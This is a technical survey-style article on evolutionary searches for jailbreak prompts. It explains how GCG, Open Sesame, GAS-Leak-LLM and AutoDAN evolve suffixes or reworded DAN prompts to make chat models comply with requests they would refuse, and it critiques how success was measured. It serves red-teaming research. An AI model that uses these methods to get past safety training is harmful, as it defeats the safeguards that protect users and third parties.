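# Genetic and evolutionary algorithms for jailbreak prompt search

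## What is an evolutionary search for jailbreak prompts?

An evolutionary search for jailbreak prompts is an automated way to find text that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A program keeps a set of candidate prompts, scores each by how the model responds, and makes new candidates by combining and altering those that scored best. Over many rounds the scores tend to rise. The method applies genetic algorithms, which are optimisation techniques that imitate natural selection. Researchers first used it against chat models in 2023.

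### Refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text is harmful, and the model can reproduce it after this stage, so developers add safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model sample requests with the replies they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step, people rate the model's replies and a second model learns to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its replies earn higher predicted ratings. When someone asks a model trained this way for help with a crime, it typically gives a refusal, which is a short apology and no answer.

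A jailbreak prompt is text that leads a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The term comes from software security, where a jailbreak gives users privileges that a system's maker had withheld. Safety training changes what a model tends to write but leaves much of what it learned in place. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe this training as a repair to a model that can already produce harmful text. People wrote the first jailbreak prompts for chat models by hand and shared them online.

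Developers look for jailbreak prompts themselves so that they can train against them or filter them before others find them. This is called red-teaming. Outside researchers do it too, and Zou and colleagues sent their preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The work has to be repeated for each new model. According to *RedDarwin* (2026), which evolves attacks on frontier models, older jailbreaks often become less reliable as safeguards improve, and an attack developed against one model may transfer poorly to another. A team that writes every prompt by hand will struggle to keep up, which is the practical reason to automate the search.

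### Why the search is hard

Attacks on image classifiers change many pixel values slightly in whatever direction increases the error. They find that direction using the gradient, which measures how the output changes when each input number changes a little. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) explains why this doesn't carry over to sentences. Text is made of separate units, so a word can't be increased slightly the way a pixel value can, and a reader can see every change.

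The space is also far too large to search exhaustively. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible strings of 20 tokens. Even changing just one token in a given string can produce about 640,000 different strings.

A small edit can also have a large effect. In one of Alzantot and colleagues' examples, a classifier rated a hostile film review negative with 78% confidence. Replacing five words with near-synonyms, such as "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", made it rate the review positive with 60% confidence. Chat models can be just as sensitive to wording. Where Zou and colleagues' attack failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. A search can therefore try a prompt that is only a few words away from working and get no sign that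 it is close.

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a 20-token suffix to a request and tries to raise the target likelihood. This is the probability that the target model (the one under attack) begins its reply with a chosen compliant opening. At each of 500 steps, GCG uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for every suffix token, computes the exact target likelihood for 512 of the resulting suffixes, and keeps the best one.

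GCG worked on 99 of 100 requests to Vicuna-7B, an open model, but it needs the model's weights and its suffixes are gibberish. The first evolutionary papers tried to fix both problems. GCG also works less well on newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a single try succeeds 97% of the time on Vicuna, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.

### The evolutionary loop

A genetic algorithm can do without the gradient and work from scores alone. That suits discrete text, and it suits models whose insides the searcher can't see. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the general loop as three operations. Let P(t) be the population, meaning the candidates the program holds at generation t, and let F be the function that scores them. Then

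M(t) = S(P(t); F)

Q(t) = V(M(t))

P(t+1) = E(P(t) ∪ Q(t); F)

S selects parents, V turns them into offspring, and E chooses the next population from parents and offspring together.

The loop starts from an initial population. Its members, called individuals, may be random strings, or the researcher may seed the search with prompts that already work some of the time. The program compares candidates by a number called fitness. For a jailbreak, this number comes from the target model's response and may be the target likelihood or some measure of what the reply contains.

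Selection chooses parents from the population, favouring fitter candidates. In a simple scheme, a candidate's chance of being chosen is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. Selection pressure is how strongly a scheme favours the best candidates over the rest. Crossover then combines parts of two parents into a new candidate. Mutation makes a new candidate by changing a single parent or a child produced by crossover, and can introduce material that no member of the population had.

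Many programs add elitism, which copies the best candidates unchanged into the next generation. The best score then can't fall as long as the same text always gets the same score, which isn't guaranteed when a chat model picks its words partly at random. A stopping rule ends the search when a candidate succeeds, when the program reaches a set number of generations, or when the money runs out.

### One generation by hand

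Suppose the goal is the sentence "a small boat crossed the lake". The population has four members, and fitness is the number of words that match the goal in the same position, so a perfect score is 6.

| Candidate | Phrase | Fitness | Chance at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a small bird crossed the road | 4 | 40% |
| B | one red boat left the lake | 3 | 30% |
| C | a tall man crossed his garden | 2 | 20% |
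| D | two old dogs watched the rain | 1 | 10% |

The four scores add up to 10, so dividing each score by 10 gives the chances in the last column. Elitism carries A over unchanged and leaves three places to fill. In this example, the draws produce the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and D. Crossover joins the first parent's words before a cut point to the second parent's words after it. Mutation then replaces one word at random.

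| Parents | Cut after word | After crossover | Fitness | After mutation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | a small boat left the lake | 5 | a small boat reached the lake | 5 |
| A, C | 3 | a small bird crossed his garden | 3 | a small bird crossed his lake | 4 |
| B, D | 4 | one red boat left the rain | 2 | one red cart left the rain | 1 |

With A included, the new generation scores 4, 5, 4 and 1. The mean has risen from 2.5 to 3.5 and the best score from 4 to 5. The new best phrase came from crossover, which joined A's opening to B's ending. Of the three mutations, the first made no difference, the second helped and the third hurt. The only word the best phrase still lacks is "crossed", in fourth place. A lucky mutation could supply it, or a crossover with two cuts could take just that word from A.

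The result also depends on chance. B was the only phrase containing "boat", so if B had not been selected, the population would have lost the word and crossover could not have brought it back.

A real jailbreak search is harder than this example, where the score rises with each word that matches a known sentence. Nobody knows the winning jailbreak prompt in advance, and the program has to run the target model on each candidate to score it.

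### Access, cost and measures of success

A search can require many of these runs, so researchers set a query budget, which limits the number of calls it may make to the target model. In *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) ran 100 generations of 10, 20 or 30 candidates and tried each candidate on 50 requests, for a total of 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 calls. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaking, groups genetic algorithms with beam search and random search and lists the number of model evaluations as a limitation of the whole group.

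What a call returns depends on the searcher's access to the model. White-box access gives the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and black-box access gives only its replies. Some papers draw the line elsewhere. Alzantot and colleagues call their attack black-box although it reads the classifier's confidence scores. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, treat access to output probabilities without the weights as a partial case of white-box access. Lapid and colleagues use "black-box" in the strict sense of access to text output only. The distinction affects fitness because a program can't compute the target likelihood from replies alone.

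The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests that count as answered under a stated criterion. The rate depends heavily on that criterion. Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request, which may require human judgment. A simpler rule counts any reply that contains no stock refusal phrases. The list of phrases in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "Hello!" and "illegal". Such a rule can count a complete answer as a failure because it ends with a legal warning, and can count an irrelevant reply as a success.

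*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore also measures success with a judge, a language model that decides whether the reply actually answers the request. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate was 97.1% by the phrase list and 87.5% by the judge. The rate also depends on the number of tries, so an ASR is hard to interpret without both the success criterion and the query limit. One attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* has a success rate of 12% against Claude Sonnet 4 on a single try and 44% with up to 15 queries.

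Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish high. With GPT-2, a small older model, as the yardstick, Liu and colleagues measured about 23 for a hand-written jailbreak prompt and between 459 and 1,532 for GCG's prompts, depending on the model under attack. A filter that rejects input above a threshold can catch much of what GCG produces.

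Most of the early papers share a test set, AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built to evaluate GCG. The relevant part is a list of instructions, on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and threats, that a safety-trained model should refuse. Zou and colleagues report 500 instructions, while the version Liu and colleagues used has 520. Percentages from different papers may still not be comparable, because they use different parts of the list. Zou and colleagues ran their single-request attacks on the first 100 items and tested transfer to other models on 388. Lapid and colleagues evolved their prompts on 70% of the list and tested on the other 30%.

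### Where the method came from

Nils Aall Barricelli simulated evolution on a computer at Princeton in 1954, and John Holland's book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) did much to popularize genetic algorithms. Engineers have since applied them to timetables, antennas and aerodynamic shapes. Critics include Steven Skiena, whose *Algorithm Design Manual* advises against using them for any task, partly because they are slow.

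Alzantot and colleagues used genetic algorithms to attack text classifiers in 2018. Their search kept a population of 60 variants of a sentence and ran for at most 20 generations. Fitness was the probability the classifier assigned to the wrong label. Each word in a child sentence came at random from one of its two parents, and mutation swapped a word for a near-synonym that fitted the context. On film reviews, the attack fooled the classifier 97% of the time, against 52% for a greedy baseline that applied the same mutation without a population. Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label, so the changes had mostly preserved the meaning. Alzantot and colleagues don't report that the two methods made equal numbers of queries, so some of the gap may come from extra queries rather than from evolution.

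Later attacks on classifiers changed the search. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), the attacker sees only the label, not a confidence score. The program swaps in random synonyms until the label flips, restores original words where the label stays flipped, and starts the genetic algorithm from the resulting text. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) selects candidates on several objectives at once. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) runs the genetic algorithm repeatedly, allowing one fewer word to be changed each time, and returns the last version that still fools the classifier.

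An attack on a classifier succeeds by changing its output from one of a few options to another. A chat model answers in open text, so the attack's goal and score are harder to define. Two papers in 2023 extended evolutionary attacks from classifiers to chat models, each addressing a different drawback of GCG. In September, Lapid and colleagues evolved suffixes of raw tokens using only the model's replies. In October, Liu and colleagues evolved readable prompts at the sentence and word levels, which lowered the perplexity but still required the model's probabilities.

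## How does a genetic algorithm work on raw tokens?

Open Sesame, the attack that Lapid and colleagues published in September 2023, evolves a short suffix of tokens to place after a user's unchanged request. The algorithm treats each suffix as a list of numbers, which it cuts, joins and overwrites without using the tokens' meanings.

### Suffixes as lists of numbers

Each token in a model's vocabulary has a number, so a suffix of m tokens is a list (x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) of these numbers. Lapid and colleagues tried suffixes of 20, 40 and 60 tokens and populations of 10, 20 and 30 suffixes. The program draws every token in the first population at random, so the search starts from gibberish rather than known jailbreaks.

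The program chooses each parent in a tournament, picking two suffixes at random and selecting the fitter one. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gap. In a population of 10, if the two picks always differ, the best suffix wins 20% of tournaments, the second-best about 18% and the worst none. Choosing parents at random would give each suffix a 10% chance, so the selection pressure is mild.

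Crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps what follows, which gives two children. Mutation picks positions at random and overwrites them with random tokens from the whole vocabulary. With made-up lists of six numbers, the two steps look like this:

| List | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 412, 88, 1907, 23, 650, 31 |
| Parent 2 | 7, 2290, 15, 904, 3, 118 |
| Child 1 (cut after the second number) | 412, 88, 15, 904, 3, 118 |
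| Child 2 (same cut) | 7, 2290, 1907, 23, 650, 31 |
| Child 1 after a mutation in fifth place | 412, 88, 15, 904, 1466, 118 |

Token numbers are only labels, and tokens 412 and 413 may have nothing to do with each other. Changing a token's number by one is therefore no smaller a change to the text than changing it by a thousand. The earlier attacks on classifiers could make small changes because they swapped a word for a near-synonym.

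A fifth of the population (2, 4 or 6 suffixes) survives unchanged as the elite, and children fill the remaining places. After 100 generations the program returns the best suffix it found. With a population of 10, it scores 10 suffixes in the first generation and at most 8 new ones in each of the other 99, for a total of at most 802. With a population of 30, the total is at most 2,406, which is less than 1% of the roughly 640,000 ways to change one token in a 20-token suffix. If such a small search succeeds, working suffixes must be fairly common, or the scores must guide the search unusually well.

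### One suffix for many requests

GCG can fit a separate suffix to each request. Open Sesame looks for one suffix that works on any request, which makes it a universal attack. The fitness of a suffix s is an average over 50 requests:

fitness(s) = (1/50) · Σ sim( reply(rᵢ + s), tᵢ )

rᵢ is a request, rᵢ + s is that request followed by the suffix, and tᵢ is the compliant opening the attacker wants. The function sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each text). The attacker needs only the text of the replies to compute it.

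The program draws the 50 requests from the 70% of AdvBench reserved for the search, and makes a new draw each time it scores a suffix. A suffix that works only on requests about fraud will score poorly when the draw includes other subjects, so it tends to lose out to suffixes that work more widely. Sampling also reduces the number of queries. In the 520-item version of AdvBench, the 70% comes to 364 requests, and using all of them would take about seven times as many queries.

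Scoring each suffix on a sample of requests makes the scores noisy. The two suffixes in a tournament are scored on different requests, so the winner may have had the easier set. If fitness were just the share of requests answered, a suffix that works on 80% of the training set would often score 74% or 86% on a sample of 50. The elite suffixes are also scored on new requests in each generation, so the best score can fall even though the program has kept the best suffix. For the same reason, the highest score in a run is partly luck. Lapid and colleagues guard against this by measuring the final suffix on the 30% of requests that the search never used.

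### Counting the queries

Open Sesame's smallest run tests 10 suffixes on 50 sampled requests in each of 100 generations, which takes 50,000 calls to the target model. Its largest run takes 150,000. GCG evaluates 256,000 suffixes (512 × 500) for a single request. These totals are not directly comparable, because each GCG evaluation computes the probability of a fixed opening, while each Open Sesame call has the model write a reply.

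The attacker runs the search once and can then add the suffix to any number of requests. On a commercial service, though, the search would be easy to notice, because each of those 50,000 calls would contain an openly harmful instruction.

### The results

Lapid and colleagues attacked two open 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat. They ran every combination of population size and suffix length with three embedding models (BGE, MPNet and MiniLM), and averaged each result over two random splits of AdvBench. The table gives the mean success rate over the nine combinations.

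| Setting | Vicuna-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6% | 16.3% |
| Evolved with BGE | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Evolved with MPNet | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Evolved with MiniLM | 94.3% | 97.8% |

Two of the Vicuna figures shown here come from the paper's individual results and differ from its printed averages (94.0% for BGE and 95.0% for MiniLM), but the difference is too small to matter.

A larger query budget made almost no difference. Averaged over suffix lengths and embedding models, the success rate on Vicuna was 94.8% with 50,000 queries, 95.4% with 100,000 and 94.7% with 150,000. On Llama 2 it rose from 98.2% to 98.5%. Longer suffixes didn't help either, and on Vicuna the 20-token suffixes did slightly better than the others (96.2%, against about 94%). The success rate had already levelled off at the smallest budget, perhaps well before the hundredth generation.

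### What counted as a success

The experiment's framing may have made the task easy. Lapid and colleagues told the model to begin its reply with a fixed phrase offering help if it knew the answer, and with a fixed phrase declining if it didn't. They counted a reply as a success if it began with the first phrase and contained none of five stock refusals. The fitness function also rewards replies that resemble that phrase, so the search and the test both focus on the opening words.

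A reply can pass this test without answering the request. One printed success, a reply to a request about poisoning a water supply, opens as instructed but then drifts into advice on controlling crop pests. The paper prints only the beginnings of replies, to avoid publishing sensitive text, so readers can't judge how many of the others would have been useful to an attacker. A strict match would also reject two of the Vicuna replies that Lapid and colleagues show as successes, because they begin with other words.

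The baseline is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say whether the "no attack" runs kept the instruction about the opening phrase. If they did, the instruction alone achieved almost nothing on Vicuna, and adding a suffix raised the rate by about 94 percentage points. Otherwise, that gain combines the effects of the suffix and the instruction. Llama 2's 16.3% is weak evidence that the runs kept the instruction, since a model would rarely open with that exact phrase unprompted.

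Even with the instruction in both conditions, the comparison wouldn't show that evolution was responsible, because random tokens might disturb the model enough on their own. Success rates fell as low as 72.1% when Lapid and colleagues tried the suffixes on larger models, and they argue that this variation shows the method does more than add random tokens. But those rates all come from evolved suffixes. A direct test would measure random suffixes under the same instruction. The first generation of every run consists of such suffixes, so reporting its success rate would have done much to settle the question.

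The phrase match also weakens the comparison between models. Lapid and colleagues conclude that the Llama models appear less robust than Vicuna, but Llama 2 may have scored higher because it follows formatting instructions more closely. A model that does this will produce the required opening more often, regardless of what comes next.

Some of these doubts came up in peer review before the paper appeared in the journal *Applied Sciences* in August 2024. One reviewer thought the idea of a universal jailbreak too ambitious and asked for measures of success, such as the severity of the content. The reviewer also asked why results from two models should generalise. Lapid and colleagues replied that their metric was the phrase match, explained their choice of models and maintained that the method would work on any language model. The experiments don't establish that, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned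 Llama and the two targets are therefore closely related. In the journal version, Lapid and colleagues also acknowledge that the leading commercial models resist attack better, and that even white-box attacks score low against them.

### Why the suffixes are gibberish

The evolved suffixes mix fragments of words, several alphabets and scraps of computer code. This is because every token is drawn at random from a vocabulary that contains all these things, and crossover cuts the suffixes at a random point. Fitness depends only on the model's reply, so a readable suffix would have no advantage. Readable suffixes are also a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so the search is very unlikely to find any.

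Unreadable text is easy to detect. Lapid and colleagues concede that another language model or a perplexity measure might flag the "garbage" tokens, and they list the visible change to the prompt as a limitation. *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models* (Sun and Karafili, 2026) also searches without access to the model's internals, but it recombines ordinary words and starts from prompts that people have found effective.

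Raw tokens also have a practical drawback. A chat service accepts text, so an attacker has to turn the list of token numbers into characters, which the service then splits into tokens again. The new tokens may not match the originals, especially where crossover has joined two fragments, and then the model receives a different list from the one the program is evolving. Defenders can also learn less from gibberish than from a readable jailbreak about what the model mishandled.

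### A token-level search in 2026

Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026) reuse Open Sesame's design on newer models in *GAS-Leak-LLM*. They keep the population of 10, the 100 generations, one-point crossover, random replacement, an elite, and an instruction to begin the reply with a compliant phrase. Each score uses 20 sampled requests, so a run takes 10 × 100 × 20 = 20,000 queries.

Some suffixes still begin as random tokens, but others now begin as English sentences. To make these, the program samples from 5,000 common English words and has a language model write a sentence that uses the sampled words. The sentences are unrelated to the harmful request. Crossover and mutation then treat them like any other list of tokens, and neither step keeps them grammatical.

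The scoring also differs: a reply that contains a stock refusal gets −1, and any other reply gets its similarity to the target reply minus its similarity to a typical refusal. A score of 0.6 or more counts as a jailbreak. The paper doesn't make clear whether one refusal gives −1 to that reply or to the whole suffix. If it applies to the whole suffix, a suffix that worked on 20% of requests would have practically no chance of getting through 20 of them without a refusal. Nearly every candidate would then tie at −1, and the search could not rank them.

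Anifer and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B. Their baseline keeps the instruction about the opening but omits the suffix, a comparison that Open Sesame left unclear.

| Condition | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 5.96% | 92.88% |
| Evolved from random tokens | 11.96% | 89.69% |
| Evolved from sentences | 19.60% | 90.93% |

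On Qwen, the instruction was enough by itself, and every kind of evolved suffix did slightly worse than no suffix. A very high success rate may therefore have nothing to do with the evolved text. Anifer and colleagues describe this Qwen model as a base version, without the instruction tuning that the Llama model had received, and they attribute Llama's greater resistance to that tuning. But the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

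The best result on Llama was a rise from 31 of the 520 requests to about 102. Suffixes that began as sentences did better than those that began as random tokens. Cutting the suffixes short lowered the rate from 18.4% to 13.2%. Raising the tournament size from two to three, which strengthens selection, increased the rate only from 14.6% to 17.0%.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Anifer and colleagues held no requests back for testing and scored the finished suffixes on all 520, including those the search had sampled. They also don't report testing unevolved suffixes, so part of the improvement could come from adding any text of that length. The two papers differ in how they score replies and how many queries they allow, so the drop from Open Sesame's 98% on Llama 2 to under 20% on Llama 3.2 doesn't by itself show progress in safety training, though the newer model may well be harder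 to attack.

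## How does the hierarchical genetic algorithm work on sentences and words?

AutoDAN, the readable alternative to Open Sesame, starts from a human-written jailbreak prompt and recombines its sentences and words. Liu and colleagues released it in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The name AutoDAN refers to DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a series of role-play prompts that ChatGPT users began sharing in 2022. The attack has two versions. AutoDAN-GA exchanges sentences between prompts, and AutoDAN-HGA (the H stands for hierarchical) also exchanges words.

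### Starting from a human-written prompt

Hand-written jailbreaks work some of the time, so Liu and colleagues expected to find better prompts close to an existing one. The DAN prompt they started from worked on 178 of the 520 AdvBench requests with Vicuna-7b, but on only 12 with Llama-2-7b-chat. Searching near a known prompt also keeps the candidates in ordinary prose.

The algorithm needs a varied starting population because crossover between identical prompts changes nothing. The program therefore has GPT-4 reword the original prompt once for each member of the population. These versions keep the original's meaning and logical order but differ in word choice and sentence structure. Liu and colleagues wanted them to stay close to a prompt that works, yet differ enough to prevent premature convergence. These goals conflict, and the paper doesn't measure how varied the starting population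 was.

Liu and colleagues don't state the population size either. *CRaFT* (2026), a study of the internal features behind refusals, uses AutoDAN as a baseline with a population of 16 prompts. It runs the version included in *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of jailbreak methods. The examples below also assume 16 prompts.

Unlike Open Sesame, AutoDAN runs a new search for each request, so it produces 520 prompts for 520 requests.

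### Two levels of search

AutoDAN-GA can only rearrange the sentences it started with, apart from a rare rewrite by GPT-4, so it can't remove an unhelpful word that appears in every version of a sentence by exchanging sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a prompt as a set of sentences and each sentence as a set of words, and search both levels. They call the upper level "paragraph-level" and the lower one "sentence-level", but "sentence round" and "word round" are clearer because they describe what the program exchanges.

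AutoDAN-HGA repeats a cycle of five word rounds followed by one sentence round. Each round begins by computing the fitness of every prompt. The search runs for at most 100 iterations. If each round counts as one iteration, a full search has about 83 word rounds and 17 sentence rounds.

Most searches on the weaker models end sooner. The program stops when the opening of the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals. It then returns the prompt with the highest fitness.

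### Selecting parents

The fitness S of a prompt is the logarithm of the target likelihood:

S = log P(opening | prompt + request) = Σ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability the model assigns to token j of the compliant opening, given the prompt, the request and the opening's earlier tokens. For an opening of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, the target likelihood is 0.01 and the fitness is about −4.6. Fitness is always negative, and a value nearer zero is better.

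In a sentence round, the top 10% of prompts pass unchanged into the next generation as the elite. The program fills the other places with children, whose parents it draws using a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities:

chance of prompt i = exp(Sᵢ) / Σ exp(Sⱼ)

Since S is a logarithm, exp(S) is just the target likelihood again. A prompt's chance of becoming a parent is therefore proportional to how likely it makes the compliant opening. With three prompts, the numbers might look like this:

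| Prompt | Target likelihood | Fitness | Chance at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | −4.6 | 67% |
| B | 0.004 | −5.5 | 27% |
| C | 0.001 | −6.9 | 7% |

Selection can become very strong under this formula. If one prompt makes the opening 100 times as likely as each of 14 others does, it is selected in 100 of every 114 draws, or 88%. In Open Sesame's tournaments, the best of 10 suffixes is selected in about 20% of draws, however large its lead. Averaging the log-probabilities over the opening's tokens, instead of adding them, would make selection much weaker.

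The formula's sum also covers only as many prompts as there are places to fill. If read literally, the formula excludes the elite from the draw, so the best prompts would survive without producing children. Liu and colleagues don't describe such a rule, and it may be a notation error.

### Exchanging and rewriting sentences

The program takes the selected parents two at a time. Half the time it passes both on unchanged. Otherwise it splits each prompt into sentences and picks five random breakpoints, or fewer if the prompts are short. For each stretch between breakpoints, a coin toss decides which child gets the first parent's sentences and which gets the second's. The example below uses two breakpoints, after the first and third sentences.

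| Position | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Child 1 takes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop opens at nine. | Our doors open at nine. | Parent 1 |
| 2 | Bread is on the left. | You will find bread on the left. | Parent 2 |
| 3 | Milk is at the back. | The milk is in the back row. | Parent 2 |
| 4 | Please pay at the desk. | Pay the cashier as you leave. | Parent 1 |

The child still makes sense because both parents are rewordings of the same text, so their third sentences, for example, serve the same purpose. Open Sesame cut its token lists at random points, without any such correspondence between the parents. Sentence positions can still fail to match if GPT-4 merges two sentences in one version. Every later sentence would then be off by one, and a child could repeat one idea and omit another.

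After crossover, each child has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewrites the whole prompt. With about 15 children per sentence round, GPT-4 rewrites one prompt every six or seven rounds on average. A full AutoDAN-HGA search has 17 sentence rounds, so it would include two or three rewrites. AutoDAN-GA uses all 100 rounds for sentences, so a full search would average about 15. Many searches in both versions would end early and include fewer rewrites. Most of GPT-4's influence on the hierarchical version must therefore come from the initial population.

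### Scoring words

In a word round, the program estimates which words help and spreads them through the population. It ignores common words and proper nouns. Every other word w gets the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, written a(w). The program then averages this with the word's stored score m(w) from earlier rounds:

new m(w) = ( old m(w) + a(w) ) / 2

A word without a stored score starts with a(w). Suppose the population has four phrases:

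| Label | Phrase | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | a brisk walk by the river | −2 |
| B | a quick walk by the canal | −4 |
| C | a brisk stroll by the canal | −6 |
| D | a quick stroll by the river | −8 |

The first round gives these scores:

| Word | Appears in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| walk | A and B | −3 |
| brisk | A and C | −4 |
| river | A and D | −5 |
| canal | B and C | −5 |
| quick | B and D | −6 |
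| stroll | C and D | −7 |

The program keeps the K highest-scoring words in a dictionary and uses them to replace near-synonyms in the prompts. With K set to 4, the dictionary holds "walk", "brisk", "river" and "canal". "Brisk" replaces "quick" and "walk" replaces "stroll", so phrase D becomes "a brisk walk by the river", the same as A. B and C also become identical to each other. The population now has more of its apparently better words, but only two different phrases instead of four.

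Liu and colleagues average over rounds because fitness can be unstable, and they call this "momentum", a term from optimisation. Suppose the prompts containing "brisk" average −3 in the second round and −5 in the third. The stored score goes from −4 to −3.5 and then to −4.25, so it moves much less than the averages do. The latest round counts for half of the score, the one before it for a quarter, and earlier rounds for less.

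The dictionary can also bring back a word that has disappeared from every prompt, as long as the word is still in the dictionary and a prompt contains one of its near-synonyms. It never adds a word that hasn't appeared in any prompt, so in this respect a word round is more like crossover than mutation.

The score is a crude measure of a word's effect because it also reflects everything else in the prompts that contain the word. A word that appears in only one prompt gets that prompt's fitness as its score, even if the fitness is entirely due to another sentence.

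The published procedure also favors worse synonyms when the dictionary holds several for a word, because the fitness scores are negative. It goes through the synonyms in turn and picks each with a probability equal to its score divided by the total of all their scores. If a prompt contained "swift" and the dictionary held "brisk" at −4 and "quick" at −6, the formula would give "brisk" a probability of 40% and "quick", the worse word, 60%. A working program would have to shift the scores above zero before applying the formula.

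The pseudocode for word rounds doesn't protect an elite either. It edits every prompt, so a bad replacement could damage the best one. Only sentence rounds guarantee that the best prompts pass through unchanged.

### Results on three models from 2023

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on Vicuna-7b, Guanaco-7b (another fine-tuned Llama model) and Llama-2-7b-chat. For comparison, they ran GCG for 1,000 steps on each request. Each cell in the table gives two success rates, the first measured with the phrase list and the second with a GPT-4 judge. The judge's verdicts matched those of a majority of five people on 45 of 50 replies.

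| Prompt or attack | Vicuna-7b | Guanaco-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 34.2% / 33.8% | 36.2% / 35.4% | 2.3% / 3.5% |
| GCG | 97.1% / 87.5% | 98.1% / 97.5% | 45.4% / 43.1% |
| AutoDAN-GA | 97.3% / 95.0% | 98.3% / 94.6% | 56.2% / 58.5% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7% / 91.7% | 98.5% / 93.7% | 60.8% / 65.6% |

The judge's figures are the better test, because GCG and AutoDAN both stop when the reply contains no phrase from the list, so they will tend to score well when graded by that list. *HarmBench* raises the same concern about attacks that use one classifier both to guide the search and to grade the result.

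On Vicuna and Guanaco, all three automated attacks succeed on at least 97% of requests by the phrase list, which is too close to tell them apart. By the judge's scoring, GCG does better than both AutoDAN versions on Guanaco, and the simpler AutoDAN-GA does better than AutoDAN-HGA on both models. The case that AutoDAN is stronger than GCG therefore depends on Llama 2, where AutoDAN-HGA succeeded on 316 requests by the phrase list and GCG on 236. By the judge's scoring, AutoDAN-HGA led by 117 requests.

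AutoDAN's clearer advantage is readability. On Llama 2, prompts from the hierarchical version had an average perplexity of 54 and those from AutoDAN-GA 40, against 1,028 for GCG. AutoDAN's prompts also got past a perplexity filter. The hierarchical version had higher perplexity than AutoDAN-GA on Vicuna too (46 against 37), though the two were almost equal on Guanaco. Swapping words without regard to the rest of the sentence probably makes the text slightly less natural.

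The hierarchical version of AutoDAN was also faster than GCG, averaging 715 seconds per request on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 922 for GCG. For all 520 requests, that is about 103 hours instead of 133.

### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues measured the value of AutoDAN's parts in an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with and without certain components. They began with a basic genetic algorithm and added one part at a time. These are the results on Llama 2:

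| Version | Phrase list | Judge | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic genetic algorithm | 27.3% | 28.1% | 838 |
| + hand-written DAN prompt as the start | 41.5% | 42.1% | 767 |
| + mutation written by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 58.5% | 723 |
| + word rounds (AutoDAN-HGA) | 60.8% | 65.6% | 715 |

For the first row, Liu and colleagues replaced the DAN prompt with a plainer one of similar length that also encouraged the model to answer. The 14-point gain in the second row therefore shows the value of a better starting prompt, but is little evidence of how the algorithm would do with no starting prompt. The times fall because the program stops at its first apparent success, which a stronger search reaches sooner.

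Most of the improvement came before the hierarchy. The human-written start and GPT-4's rewording added about 29 points between them by the phrase list, and the word rounds added 4.6, or 24 more requests out of 520. A difference that small could be chance. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.562 × 0.438 / 520 + 0.608 × 0.392 / 520 ) ≈ 0.031

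or about 3 points. The gain is then 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 points. The two earlier gains are each nearly five standard errors. By the judge, the word rounds added 7.1 points, or 37 requests, which is about 2.4 standard errors and harder to dismiss.

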